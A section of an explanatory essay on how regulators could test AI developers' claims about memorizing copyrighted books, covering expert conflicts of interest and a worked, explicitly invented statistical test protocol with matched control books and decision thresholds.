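The most useful part of the plan is the exchange of written claims before the hearing. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the two sides agreed on many of the technical facts. Where parties still disagree after the exchange, another test will usually be cheaper and more informative than a hearing.

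### Experts with a stake

Few people specialize in measuring memorization, and some of the leading ones, including Mark Lemley and several of Cooper's coauthors, have ties to developers. In litigation, one side usually pays the experts who produce the figures.

The EU's independence rules cover only some conflicts of interest. When the European Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can raise objections. But an expert working for a newspaper that was suing OpenAI might have no ties to any AI company, although the expert's mandatory declaration of interests might reveal the connection. In a copyright dispute, a regulator should ask about the expert's clients on both sides and go back further than a year.

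Excluding everyone with a connection to either side could leave nobody who understands the tests. A regulator could instead have experts from both sides criticize the protocol, then pay an independent statistician to run it. Publishing the code would let either side check the statistician's work.

Checking also catches ordinary mistakes. In 2025, in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, one of the company's data scientists submitted a statement about how many user conversations it should hand over as a sample. One citation had the wrong title and authors because the company's lawyers had used Claude to format it. The judge struck out the paragraph that relied on it.

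### A worked example: "Our model does not reproduce books"

Suppose a developer makes this claim in a submission about version 7 of its chatbot. The regulator asks what the claim means, and the developer replies that, with web search off, the chatbot reproduces passages from fewer than 1 in 100 books. The regulator decides to test both the original claim and the narrower one. The numbers and results here are invented.

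The regulator draws 1,000 books at random from a national library catalog, all published well before the model's training cutoff. It also picks 50 bestsellers by hand. A passage from one of these bestsellers can refute the original claim, but the regulator excludes all 50 from the rate because they weren't chosen at random.

For each of the 1,000 older books, the regulator finds a control book of the same genre and similar length, published after the chatbot's release and, where possible, written by the same author. Using the release date means the regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's word about when the training data ends. Revised editions and reprinted stories don't qualify as controls.

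**The query budget.** The regulator picks 20 random passages of 100 words from each book and asks the chatbot ten times to continue each one word for word:

2,000 books × 20 passages × 10 attempts = 400,000 requests

At one cent per request, this costs $4,000. At the roughly 25 cents per request that Ahmed and colleagues paid for much longer conversations with Claude, it would cost $100,000. The bestsellers add 10,000 requests. The regulator gets written permission for the test but doesn't tell the developer which books it will use or when it will run the test. It deposits a sealed list of the books with a third party so that nobody can swap titles later.

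A book's score is the length of the longest run of consecutive words from the book in any reply, not counting words that were in the prompt. Before scoring, a reviewer who doesn't know whether the book is old or new removes text that it quotes from elsewhere, such as scripture or song lyrics.

The test counts an older book as reproduced if its score is at least 37 words and higher than every newer book's. By Cooper and colleagues' reasoning, if the newer books are well matched, a book the model has never seen has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of outscoring them all. The test should therefore produce no more than about one false alarm per 1,000 books on average.

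The original claim fails if any older book or bestseller has a score of at least 100 words that also beats every newer book. The narrower claim depends on the number of older books that count as reproduced:

| Older books reproduced, out of 1,000 | Verdict on "fewer than 1 in 100" |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Supported, for this method of prompting |
| 5 to 19 | Undecided |
| 20 or more | Refuted |

If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of a count of four or fewer would be only about 3%. The chance of a count of 20 or more would be about 4% even if the test added three false alarms on average, an allowance that leaves some room for controls that were unrepresentative by chance. The regulator publishes this rule before sending the first request.

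The highest score for any newer book is 22 words, so the 37-word minimum applies. Of the older books, 27 count as reproduced, and nine of those have scores of at least 100 words, so both claims fail. The estimated rate is 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8% to 3.9%.

If the count had been 12, the regulator would have had to publish "undecided". It could have tested another 1,000 books only if the protocol had provided for a second test and set stricter limits to account for it. Without that rule, the regulator could keep adding books until it got the answer it wanted.

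If the count had been zero, the developer could say that this test supported the narrower claim, but not that the chatbot never reproduces books. With ten attempts, the test has a 95% chance of catching a passage only if the chatbot produces it in at least 26% of attempts. Even if the chatbot always reproduced the same 1% of a book, testing 20 random passages would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of it.

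The regulator gives the developer 21 days to respond, the same as the EU's minimum for replies to preliminary findings in AI Act cases. It then publishes the protocol, the list of books, the scores, the code and the developer's response. It shares the model's full replies only with approved researchers, because the replies contain long passages from copyrighted books.

The finding should be as specific as the test: "With web search off, version 7 reproduced at least 37 consecutive words from 2.7% of the sampled books, when given 100 words at a time and ten attempts per passage." If the developer had also claimed that the weights contain no books, the long passages would refute that too. A result of 0% would not have settled that claim, and the regulator would have needed to repeat the test with the filters off.
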